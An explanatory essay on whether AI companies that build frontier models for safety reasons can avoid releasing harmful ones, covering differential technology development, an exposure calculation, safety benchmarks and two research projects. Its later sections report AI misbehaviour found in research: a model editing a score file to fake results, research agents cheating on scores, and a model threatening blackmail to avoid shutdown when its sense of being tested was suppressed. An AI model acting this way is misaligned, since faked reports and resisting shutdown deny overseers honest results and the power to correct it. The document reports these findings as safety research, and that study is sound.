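# Safety-oriented AI companies: can building frontier models for protective ends avoid releasing harmful ones?

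## What a safety-oriented AI company is and what is in dispute

A safety-oriented AI company is an AI developer whose stated purpose is to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Some of these companies also build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, is the best-known example. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021 and said they wanted a company that put safety first. Anthropic trains a family of models called Claude and sells access to them. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

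Anthropic also warns that the technology it sells could end in catastrophe. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public, and 93 of the 335 pages list risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The length of the list is weak evidence of what anyone at the company believes, because American companies must disclose risks before they sell shares. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common. But Anthropic gave a similar warning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), when securities law did not require it. It conceded that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be robustly "helpful, honest, and harmless". Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, found only brief mentions of existential risk in the prospectus and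 thought Anthropic was playing the danger down (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its statement of how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic acknowledged that building frontier AI puts it in a "peculiar position", which it described as a "calculated bet". It argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. In 2023 the company had also argued that the most serious safety problems may only appear in near-human-level systems, so researchers need such systems to study.

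Some critics of this strategy come from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. One of his colleagues put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, as Semafor reported in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). That estimate is one employee's guess, but it shows that people who share the company's fears can disagree about its strategy.

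The dispute is over whether powerful AI is coming even if safety-oriented companies don't build it, and whether the benefits of having a careful developer at the frontier outweigh the harm of making the technology arrive sooner. Anthropic acknowledged the second question in 2023, when it wrote that it had to avoid a situation in which safety-motivated research speeds up the deployment of dangerous technologies.

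### How a frontier model comes about and reaches people

A frontier model begins with pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, code and images, and sets up a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights). A training program gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After training on trillions of words, using many thousands of specialised chips, the network can write prose, translate and program.

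In 2019, several of Anthropic's later founders helped to work out how predictably models improve with more computation and data. Overall performance improves at a regular rate, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. Particular abilities are harder to foresee, and Anthropic itself points to sudden, unpredictable differences between small models and large ones. A developer can therefore set out to make a model more capable in general, but finds out only afterwards which particular abilities it has gained.

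A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer. Further training turns it into an assistant. People or other models compare its answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers also give the model problems with checkable solutions, such as programming tasks, and reward success.

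Testing comes next, though much of it also happens during training. Staff and outside evaluators measure what the model can do in dangerous fields such as virology or hacking, and try to provoke it into behaving badly. Singh writes in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that tests can reveal failures but cannot prove that no serious problem remains.

Many developers then use the model for their own coding and research, often before anyone outside the company sees it. This is called internal deployment, and it matters because a model can affect the world without being publicly released.

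Developers can release a model through an interface or by publishing its weights, the parameters it learned in training. Most companies that sell frontier models use an interface, which lets users send requests to a model running on the developer's computers without receiving the weights. The developer can then filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. It can also restrict the model to vetted users, such as people who defend computer networks, which is called trusted access. If the developer publishes the weights, called open weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model or train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall it.

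### Capability, propensity and what can go wrong

A model's capabilities are what it can do if someone directs it to, such as finding a hole in a hospital's computer network and breaking in through it. Its propensities are what it tends to do of its own accord. If a clerk asks two equally capable models to fetch a patient's record and the system denies them access, one might report the problem while the other breaks in to finish the job. These models have very different propensities, but a test of skill alone would not tell them apart.

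Misuse is harm that a person does with a model's help, as when a criminal has the model write a program that locks a hospital's files for ransom. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developer or user did not intend. In 2023, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, planned to create a small case of misalignment deliberately, in an experiment that Vox described. His variant of Claude would have a public goal of answering the user helpfully and a private goal, hidden from the user, of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to find out whether standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would remove the hidden goal. The researchers would plant this goal themselves, but they worry that a model capable enough to hide a goal could develop one in training without anyone planting it.

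Safeguards are the measures around a model that limit harm. In the hospital case, they might include training the model to refuse to write the ransom program, filtering out the request before it reaches the model, and checking who holds the account. These measures can fail. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company told investors there can be "no assurance" that its safeguards will prove adequate or that it will correctly identify the capabilities that need restricting. The second risk is arguably more serious, because a developer won't build a safeguard against a capability it hasn't noticed.

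Existential safety, which is narrower than safety in the everyday sense, means preventing AI from killing humanity or permanently ending its control over its future. A ransomware attack on a hospital can kill patients, but people can then repair the network and change the rules. If AI systems ran the power grids and armies and no one could switch them off, people would have no such chance to recover. A company can therefore do well on ordinary safety, with polite models and few scandals, and still have achieved little on existential safety.

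### What the companies build

"Safety-oriented" describes a purpose, and the companies that claim the purpose build quite different things.

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell frontier models, and OpenAI was founded with safety-oriented aims. OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence first. The principles it published in 2026 no longer contain that promise (Euronews, 2026). OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). Whether OpenAI still counts as safety-oriented is open to argument, but it remains the clearest precedent for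 Anthropic's reasoning.

Safe Superintelligence Inc., which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, is working towards superintelligence (AI that surpasses people across most intellectual tasks) without selling products along the way. The company's *Superintelligence is within reach* describes a plan to raise capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead of them. The company has not released a model, so outsiders cannot use one to check whether it is following this plan.

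Other organisations are researching different kinds of AI system. Conjecture, a start-up, has investigated an architecture with bounded capabilities and reasoning that people could follow. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, works on AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.

The remaining group trains no frontier models and makes protective tools or tests for other developers' models. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, measures what new models can do, and Apollo Research tests models for deception. These organisations show that some safety work on frontier models is possible without training one, but they depend on other developers to build the models and have only as much access as those developers grant.

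### Two questions that need separate answers

People who argue about these companies often confuse whether a company raises or lowers the total risk from AI with whether the models it releases are less dangerous than other companies' models.

The answers can differ. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a careful company releases a model in January, and people who try to get its help with a cyberattack succeed once in 1,000 attempts. A rival is working on an equally capable model with laxer safeguards, on which they would succeed 50 times in 1,000. Without the January launch, the rival would have finished in eighteen months. But its engineers learn from the launch what is possible, its investors agree to pay for more chips, and it finishes in ten. The careful company has released the safest model of the year, but its launch has also led to attackers getting the laxer model eight months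 earlier.

Total risk may not have gone up in this story. Defenders may have used the careful company's model to repair their networks during those ten months, and they might have been slower without it. But no test of the January model, however thorough, could determine whether total risk rose.

Anthropic has acted on this difference. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, then began to release it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic explained the decision as caution about demonstrating frontier capabilities, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. That concern applies even to a model that is safe to use, so a company that asked only whether its own model was safe would have had no reason to wait.

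The two questions can also have different answers for the same piece of research. RLHF makes models more likely to do what people ask, which is a safety property and also what makes a chatbot worth paying for. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the field often debates whether RLHF "really" was safety research, and said it was, since later safety methods built on it. One could agree and still think that RLHF raised total risk by making AI profitable sooner.

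Evaluators can compare two companies' models by running the same tests on both and by looking at incidents. Measuring a company's effect on total risk would require a comparison with a world in which the company never existed or never built frontier models, which nobody can observe. Critics and defenders who make claims about total risk therefore both rely on judgements about what rivals would otherwise have done.

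### What "harmful system" can mean

Whether a company can avoid releasing harmful models depends on what counts as harmful. In the plainest sense, a harmful model is one that people misuse. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic's prospectus gave cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons as examples, and described the guardrails and trusted access programs that the company says it uses against them. In these cases the developer and the model may both behave as intended, and the harm comes from the user.

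A system can also cause harm on its own. Anthropic told investors that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. According to CBS News, the company's examples include models that resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation. Vetting users does little to prevent this, because the user may have asked for something innocent.

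Other systems do no damage themselves but speed up the development of more dangerous successors. A model that writes good research code can pass every test for misuse and misalignment and still leave less time to prepare for the next model. Anthropic said in the prospectus that models that help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. The Los Angeles Times reported that METR had found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Mowshowitz believes that AI that improves its successors is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

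A company could contribute to this kind of harm without releasing any dangerous model, since internal deployment is enough. But almost any useful AI research speeds up later models to some degree. If every such contribution counted as harm, no frontier developer could avoid causing it, and asking the question would be pointless. A useful assessment would compare how much sooner the dangerous successors arrive with how much of the protection against them is ready by then.

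## How differential development is meant to work

Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that protection comes first. Much of the argument about safety-oriented AI companies depends on this idea. A company that makes powerful AI arrive sooner could still reduce total risk if it brought protection forward by even more.

### From nanotechnology to AI

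The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of threats to humanity's future. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposed holding back dangerous technologies and bringing helpful ones into use sooner, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, that meant speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons.

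Bostrom considered a technology neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally. He made an exception for work by countries "we identify as responsible", which he counted as an advantage. An AI company makes much the same exception for itself when it wants to be at the frontier because it is more careful than its rivals.

He also listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could shorten the "period of vulnerability" between the invention of dangerous self-replicating nanomachines and the deployment of defences against them. The researcher Michael Nielsen disagreed in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), pointing out that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Nielsen suspected that few people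 today would count work on superintelligence as differential development, and wondered whether people's answers simply depend on which danger is getting the most attention, which in 2002 was nanotechnology.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. The original abstract of *Differential technology development* describes the principle as "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". It recommends delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it, which one of the co-authors explained in a book chapter (Anders Sandberg, *Differential Technology Development*):

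- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests would be an AI equivalent.
- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology as it is and reduce the harm it does. Seat belts do this for cars, and software that repairs security holes could do it for AI-assisted hacking.
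- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does for fossil fuels. LawZero's attempt to build AI without goals of its own fits here.

Sandbrink and his colleagues presented the approach as one perspective among several and said it couldn't replace wider governance of innovation. It also requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and be able to change the timing of its arrival, which they found was "sometimes viable". *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version, changed the name and kept both conditions.

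Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought a related idea to a much wider audience in November 2023 with his essay *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) described it as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agreed with technology's enthusiasts that delay does great harm, but thought AI was different enough from other technologies to deserve unique care. He called his position d/acc, and the cryptocurrency outlet Unchained reported him saying that this could stand for defensive, decentralized or differential acceleration. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, credited him with combining ideas that people often think conflict. The essay also had some practical influence when 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin, advertised a programme for founders of defensive start-ups.

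Buterin differs from Bostrom on decentralisation. Unchained reported that Buterin complained about plans to save the world that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope that the group uses it wisely. This complaint can be made against a safety-oriented company at the frontier even if everything it builds is protective. Someone who accepts Bostrom's exception for responsible actors will be much less troubled by it.

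### The exposure calculation

Suppose a danger arrives in *H* months and adequate protection against it arrives in *D* months. People are exposed for *D* − *H* months if the protection comes later, and not at all if it comes first.

Now suppose that a project brings the danger forward by *a* months and the protection forward by *b* months. The new exposure is

(*D* − *b*) − (*H* − *a*) = (*D* − *H*) − (*b* − *a*).

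The project therefore shortens exposure only if *b* is greater than *a*. The table gives an example with invented figures, in which the danger is 24 months away and protection is 30 months away.

| Project | *a* | *b* | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Mostly protective | 3 | 7 | 21 | 23 | 2 |
| Speeds up both equally | 5 | 5 | 19 | 25 | 6 |
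| Mostly dangerous | 5 | 2 | 19 | 28 | 9 |
| Reverses the order | 1 | 8 | 23 | 22 | 0 |

The project that speeds up both equally leaves exposure at six months, but all the preparation it didn't speed up has five fewer months before the danger arrives. For example, with the project, a law on dangerous AI systems that takes effect in month 22 would come three months after the danger instead of two months before it.

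This matters because exposed months can differ in how dangerous they are. If the chance of catastrophe is 2% in each exposed month, the total risk is about 11% over six months and about 4% over two. If the lost preparation raises the monthly chance to 3%, the six-month risk rises to about 17%. A project with *a* equal to *b* would then have raised the total risk by about half without changing the length of exposure.

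A counterargument is that if powerful AI could protect people from pandemics or nanotechnology, getting it five months sooner would remove five months of exposure to those dangers. Sandberg gave this as a reason for a "cautious but speedy" approach to AI, and said that people in AI safety still debate whether it is correct. The disagreement is partly about how dangerous the world is without advanced AI, and partly about how much people would achieve with extra months to prepare.

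*D* also has to be the date the protection comes into use, which can be long after its invention. The American military resented the locks on its nuclear weapons and was slow to adopt them. Even after it did, according to Sandberg, someone may have deliberately set the codes to a string of zeros. An AI company that publishes a protective method hasn't reached *D* until other people use the method properly.

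### Narrow tools and general models

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a proposal from a research organisation, applies this reasoning to AI tools. Forethought called rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk, but argued that some AI applications could help people to survive it. It divided the promising ones into three groups:

- Epistemic tools would help people to see what is coming. Examples are AI forecasters with good track records and systems that check facts.
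- Coordination tools would help rivals to reach agreements and keep them. AI systems might negotiate on behalf of companies or governments, or verify compliance with a treaty without leaking secrets.
- Risk-targeted tools would work on particular dangers, for example by automating AI safety research, securing computer networks or detecting new pathogens.

Forethought suggested several ways to get such tools sooner. Developers could collect specialised data, build tests of how well a tool works, and write software around an existing model to help it perform a task better. As AI takes over more research, company leaders and governments could assign more computing power to protective projects. Some obstacles have little to do with AI, such as a poor user interface or public distrust of the tool.

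Forethought found it hard to imagine bringing an important application forward by decades, and for commercially obvious ones the gain might be only weeks or a few months. But even a small gain could mean that a protection arrives before the danger instead of after it, as in the last row of the table. Forethought considered this work so neglected that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on it.

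Such tools could still hasten the danger. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) distinguished between applications by how close they are to the core of AI progress. A negotiation tool, which is far from the core, could attract investment to AI and speed up the field, or draw talented people away from other AI work and slow it down. They expected the net effect to be very small, so *a* is close to zero. A tool that automates safety research is much closer to the core, because methods for automating one kind of research may work for another.

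General models are harder to justify in these terms. A model that is better at programming and reasoning can help fix security holes and study other models' behaviour. It can also help attackers and write its successor's training code, so it tends to raise both *a* and *b*. Nielsen accepted that AI companies may need to build more capable systems to make progress on aligning them, but he still considered the practice "strongly destabilizing" because he expected it to lead to much more capable, unaligned systems.

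Tools and general models also depend on each other. Much of what Forethought proposed would make a protective tool available as soon as general AI progress allows. Someone who builds the tool on a model already for sale can treat that model's release date as fixed, but the model's developer can't, because its work changes that date. This suggests that people can do a good deal of protective work without training frontier models, although the models they can get limit the quality of their tools.

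Determining which case holds for a given model would require evidence about both dates. For *b*, the most useful evidence would be when defenders started using a protection built with the model, and whether they could have built it with an older one. If they could have, the new model deserves little credit. For *a*, one could look at how quickly rivals matched the model and whether it sped up its developer's own research. Anthropic tried to keep *a* small in 2022 by holding back the first version of Claude. A company could also publish forecasts of both dates before a project begins. The forecasts would be uncertain, but they would make it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever happened was protective.

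### Safety work that makes models more capable

Safety research can raise *a* even when nobody intends it to. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, called this a capabilities externality. A researcher tries to improve a model on some measure of safety, and the model's general capabilities, such as reasoning and accuracy on ordinary tasks, improve as a side effect.

Suppose two researchers want a model to notice when an input is unlike anything in its training data. One finds a method that improves this and changes little else. The other builds a more capable model, which notices such inputs better because it does most things better. Both can report the same gain in safety, but Hendrycks and Mazeika regarded only the first result as a clear improvement, because greater capability can help or harm safety. They showed that more accurate image classifiers tended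 to be better at detecting anomalies, but that some methods improved detection without a substantial gain in general capability.

They recommended that researchers measure a method's effect on both safety and general capabilities, and show that it improves the balance between them. Measuring this is easier than the exposure calculation because it compares two models instead of two possible histories, but it doesn't give *a* or *b* in months. A method that leaves capabilities unchanged could still speed up the field if it made a product reliable enough to attract large investments.

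Hendrycks and Mazeika considered teams that claim "the purest motivations" and conclude that they must race ahead of everyone else. They doubted that any team could reliably sustain a large lead, and argued that even a sustained lead wouldn't necessarily reduce risk more than putting the extra resources into safety research.

The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is about such an externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika objected that researchers had used it on general tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code. They argued that users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences "can amount to making models more generally intelligent". Nielsen likewise said that he and many others think some alignment and safety work has plausibly sped up superintelligence. Anthropic defended RLHF by arguing that later safety methods built on it.

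These positions are compatible. People can use RLHF to reward a model for refusing to help a poisoner or for writing better code. The objection applies much more strongly to the second use, though most commercial assistants need both. To settle whether RLHF helped overall, someone would have to estimate how much it sped up the arrival of later safety methods and how much it sped up the investment that followed popular chatbots.

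*Safetywashing* (2024) found a similar problem in the benchmarks that researchers use to measure safety. The study tested whether dozens of chat models' scores on common safety benchmarks correlated with their general capabilities and with the computing power used to train them. Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capabilities, meaning that more capable models tended to score higher on safety. A developer could therefore release a more capable model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a badly designed test could have one too.

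Both works examined models that are now long out of date, so as evidence about models they are mainly of historical interest. More recent studies have mostly found a looser connection between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between their safety and their ratings on a popular chatbot leaderboard. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and its misalignment measure in 21 models, which shrank to −0.16 when the audit covered 40.

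*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, compared models from the same family. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm.

By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable computer-use agents were generally safer on long tasks, especially among proprietary models. It excluded runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so weak models didn't count as safe merely because they failed. But capability alone wasn't enough to make agents check their assumptions or resist manipulation. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concluded that safety-specific training reduced vulnerability substantially more than general scaling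 would predict.

These studies used different tests and different measures of capability, so they don't show a trend over time, but they make it hard to argue that safety comes automatically as models improve. They also suggest that developers' choices matter. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which organisation made them. The effect sizes were 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals), on a scale where 0 means no difference between organisations. Only seven organisations had enough models for this comparison, and it doesn't show whether a protective purpose caused the differences.

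### Can anyone choose the order?

Critics of differential development doubt that anyone can tell in advance which technologies will protect people. Sandberg gives two examples of failed foresight. Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible. Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers then used it for the stealth bomber. But Sandberg replied to the critics that unreliable foresight can still be useful. He thought prediction was easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining features, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. For instance, researchers know that quantum computers could break nearly all current encryption, and they are developing encryption that would resist them.

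This reply works well for narrow tools but less well for frontier models because, as Sandberg also warned, the effects of general-purpose technologies are unpredictable and often mixed. Nielsen found that well-informed people disagree even about narrower technologies. Some told him that brain-computer interfaces were obviously defensive, and others that they were obviously offensive. He recommended regular reassessment by independent people with diverse views. By that standard, a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether its own work is protective.

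People can also use protective tools to cause harm. Nielsen noted that a country behind a missile shield might be more willing to strike first, because it has less to fear from retaliation. An army could vaccinate its own soldiers before releasing a disease. A model that finds security holes for defenders can also find them for attackers. Forethought acknowledged that its coordination tools could help a small group seize power or let people extort others with credible threats.

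One response is to look for better designs. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an online essay, asks whether people could build technologies that work only when used for defence. Another response is to include repurposing in *a*. A tool that helps attackers a little and defenders a lot may still be worth building, provided its builders count the help to attackers honestly.

The market may also limit how much funders can change which tools get built. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt conceded that companies may already be pursuing the best opportunities, and that funders with protective aims might only displace investment that would have happened anyway. Automation could later make the early work they fund trivially easy to reproduce. Still, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argued that even a temporary gain can matter if it comes at a crucial time, and that funders can choose tools with little commercial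 demand.

Nielsen's account of when markets produce safety helps to identify those tools. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet aircraft, and three of them crashed within a year. The Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets, because the danger to customers was immediate and obvious. Markets do much worse when the harm falls on third parties, takes a long time to appear or is hard to measure. Existential risk from AI has all three features, so markets are likely to undersupply protection against it.

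People can sometimes make up for this kind of neglect, as they did with solar power. Early solar panels were too expensive to compete, but supporters kept investing in them because they wanted a substitute for fossil fuels. According to Sandberg, the price of a module fell by about 20% each time the total shipped doubled. He thought this was a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or the Moon landings, which used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

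The other way to change the order is to slow down the dangerous technology, which is harder for one company to do alone. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argued that if one developer holds back, others may step in. Nielsen nevertheless thought that Bostrom had dismissed bans too quickly. He compared them to the locks on his own house, which benefit him even though they wouldn't stop a determined burglar. Restrictions that make a technology expensive to develop can delay it for years, even if they don't stop it everywhere, and the delay gives protective technology time to catch up.

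## The case for building at the frontier in order to make AI safer

Anthropic made the best-known version of this case in its 2023 *Core views on AI safety*. It expected AI to keep improving quickly because developers were increasing the computation they put into their largest models about tenfold a year. It also feared that competition might lead companies or countries to deploy systems they couldn't trust. Anthropic believed that safety researchers needed to study frontier models, and that this required "an institution which can both work with large models and prioritize safety".

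Defenders of the strategy also claim that rivals copy a careful company's practices, that governments listen to it, and that it attracts customers and staff who would otherwise go to less careful firms.

### What has to be true

The case rests on four claims, each of which could turn out to be false:

1. Rivals would build equally powerful AI at about the same time if the careful companies stayed out. This is false if rivals would have taken much longer without the careful companies' research, example or competition.
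2. Important safety research needs models at or near the frontier, and the researchers need to control those models. This is false if people elsewhere can get the same results through an interface or with open weights, without much delay.
3. A careful company at the frontier changes what others do. This is false if rivals and governments would have acted the same way without it.
4. These benefits outweigh the harm of any extra speed the company adds to AI progress, and the company stays careful for long enough to deliver them.

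Anthropic's 2023 essay offers little support for the claim about rivals. It gives evidence that AI was progressing quickly, and a footnote puts the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. But that progress included the work of members of Anthropic's founding team, who worked on scaling laws and, by the company's own account, led the effort to train GPT-3, an early large language model. The trend therefore can't show what would have happened without them. *Claude's Constitution* is more careful and says only that the bet makes sense *if* powerful AI is coming regardless.

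At least nine companies in the United States, China and Europe now train models at or close to the frontier, so one company's withdrawal would probably not stop the others. This was harder to believe in 2021, so it helps to justify staying at the frontier more than the original decision to go there.

The claim that rivals would build frontier models anyway complicates the rest of the case. If it is true, safety researchers could study rivals' models without building their own, so the argument depends on how much access they would get.

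### Research that needs frontier models

Anthropic gave four reasons why research on small models isn't enough. The most serious safety problems might only arise in near-human-level systems. Some safety methods only work on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how well safety methods work as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models would produce compelling evidence of it.

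These are reasons for someone to train frontier models. Anthropic gave a reason for safety researchers to do it themselves, arguing in a footnote that access through an interface isn't enough. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, requires the weights, and so do many experiments with further training.

Anthropic's worry about safety research that "only ever engage[s] with systems that are far behind the frontier" is an argument against being years behind. A company that always stayed a few months behind its rivals could do most of the same research and would put less pressure on them. According to a summary of *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only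 "second-best" models. The critic says that Anthropic later released models it described as advancing the frontier, starting with Claude 3 Opus, without clearly acknowledging that its policy had changed. The claim about what investors and staff were led to believe is the critic's account of private conversations, though it fits Anthropic's public explanation for holding back the first version of Claude.

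Two projects from 2026 show what access to frontier models adds. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do safety research themselves. The work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme. It covered ten kinds of failure:

- deception
- sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong)
- giving in to jailbreaks
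- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a web page or document)
- power seeking
- hallucination
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking (gaming a measure of success)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program scored the results on three to five public benchmarks. The agents could see each other's results and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

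The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed:

(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*),

where *b* is the model's score before the extra training and *s* is its score afterwards. A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall.

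According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety also spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's headline figures for deception are that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. These figures overstate the agents' advantage, because the 85% comes from their best methods, averaged over several runs, while the 20% is the average of six researchers' proposals. Anthropic said the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal. The people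 also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore declined to treat this as a direct comparison.

They listed other limits too. The agents worked only on failures that researchers already know how to measure, and nobody checked whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning. The test for lost capabilities could miss a drop of about 11 points, and the models got somewhat worse at following instructions in all ten cases. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

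Outsiders could have done most of this work. The small models had open weights and between 2 and 7 billion parameters, and the agents cost about $4 an hour in API fees, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. A university group with an AI chip and an API account could have run the main experiment, as long as someone had already built a model as good as Claude Opus 4.8.

One part did require inside access. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before it had received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the early version to 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Outsiders would have needed the developer to give them the unreleased model. This part was also the most relevant to existential safety, since developers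 may come to rely on weaker models to align stronger ones. But it was a single early experiment, and Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not invent new training methods.

The other project was in interpretability. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) describes a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to say that word later. Researchers can use it to list words that are active inside the model but absent from its output. When they asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider", which was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6, so the pattern was evidently part of the calculation.

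Anthropic used the lens in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. When asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the score file instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the scenario. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behavior may therefore have depended partly on recognizing that it was being tested, so such tests may make a model look safer than it is.

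Outsiders couldn't have audited Claude this way, because they can't see the model's internal activity through an interface. But the method also works on open models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He reported this in a commentary that Anthropic had invited (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Reproducing a discovery is easier than making it, so his result doesn't prove that outsiders would have found the method as soon. Nanda also said he would like to use the method to audit Google's Gemini models. He expected it to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses, but with many false alarms.

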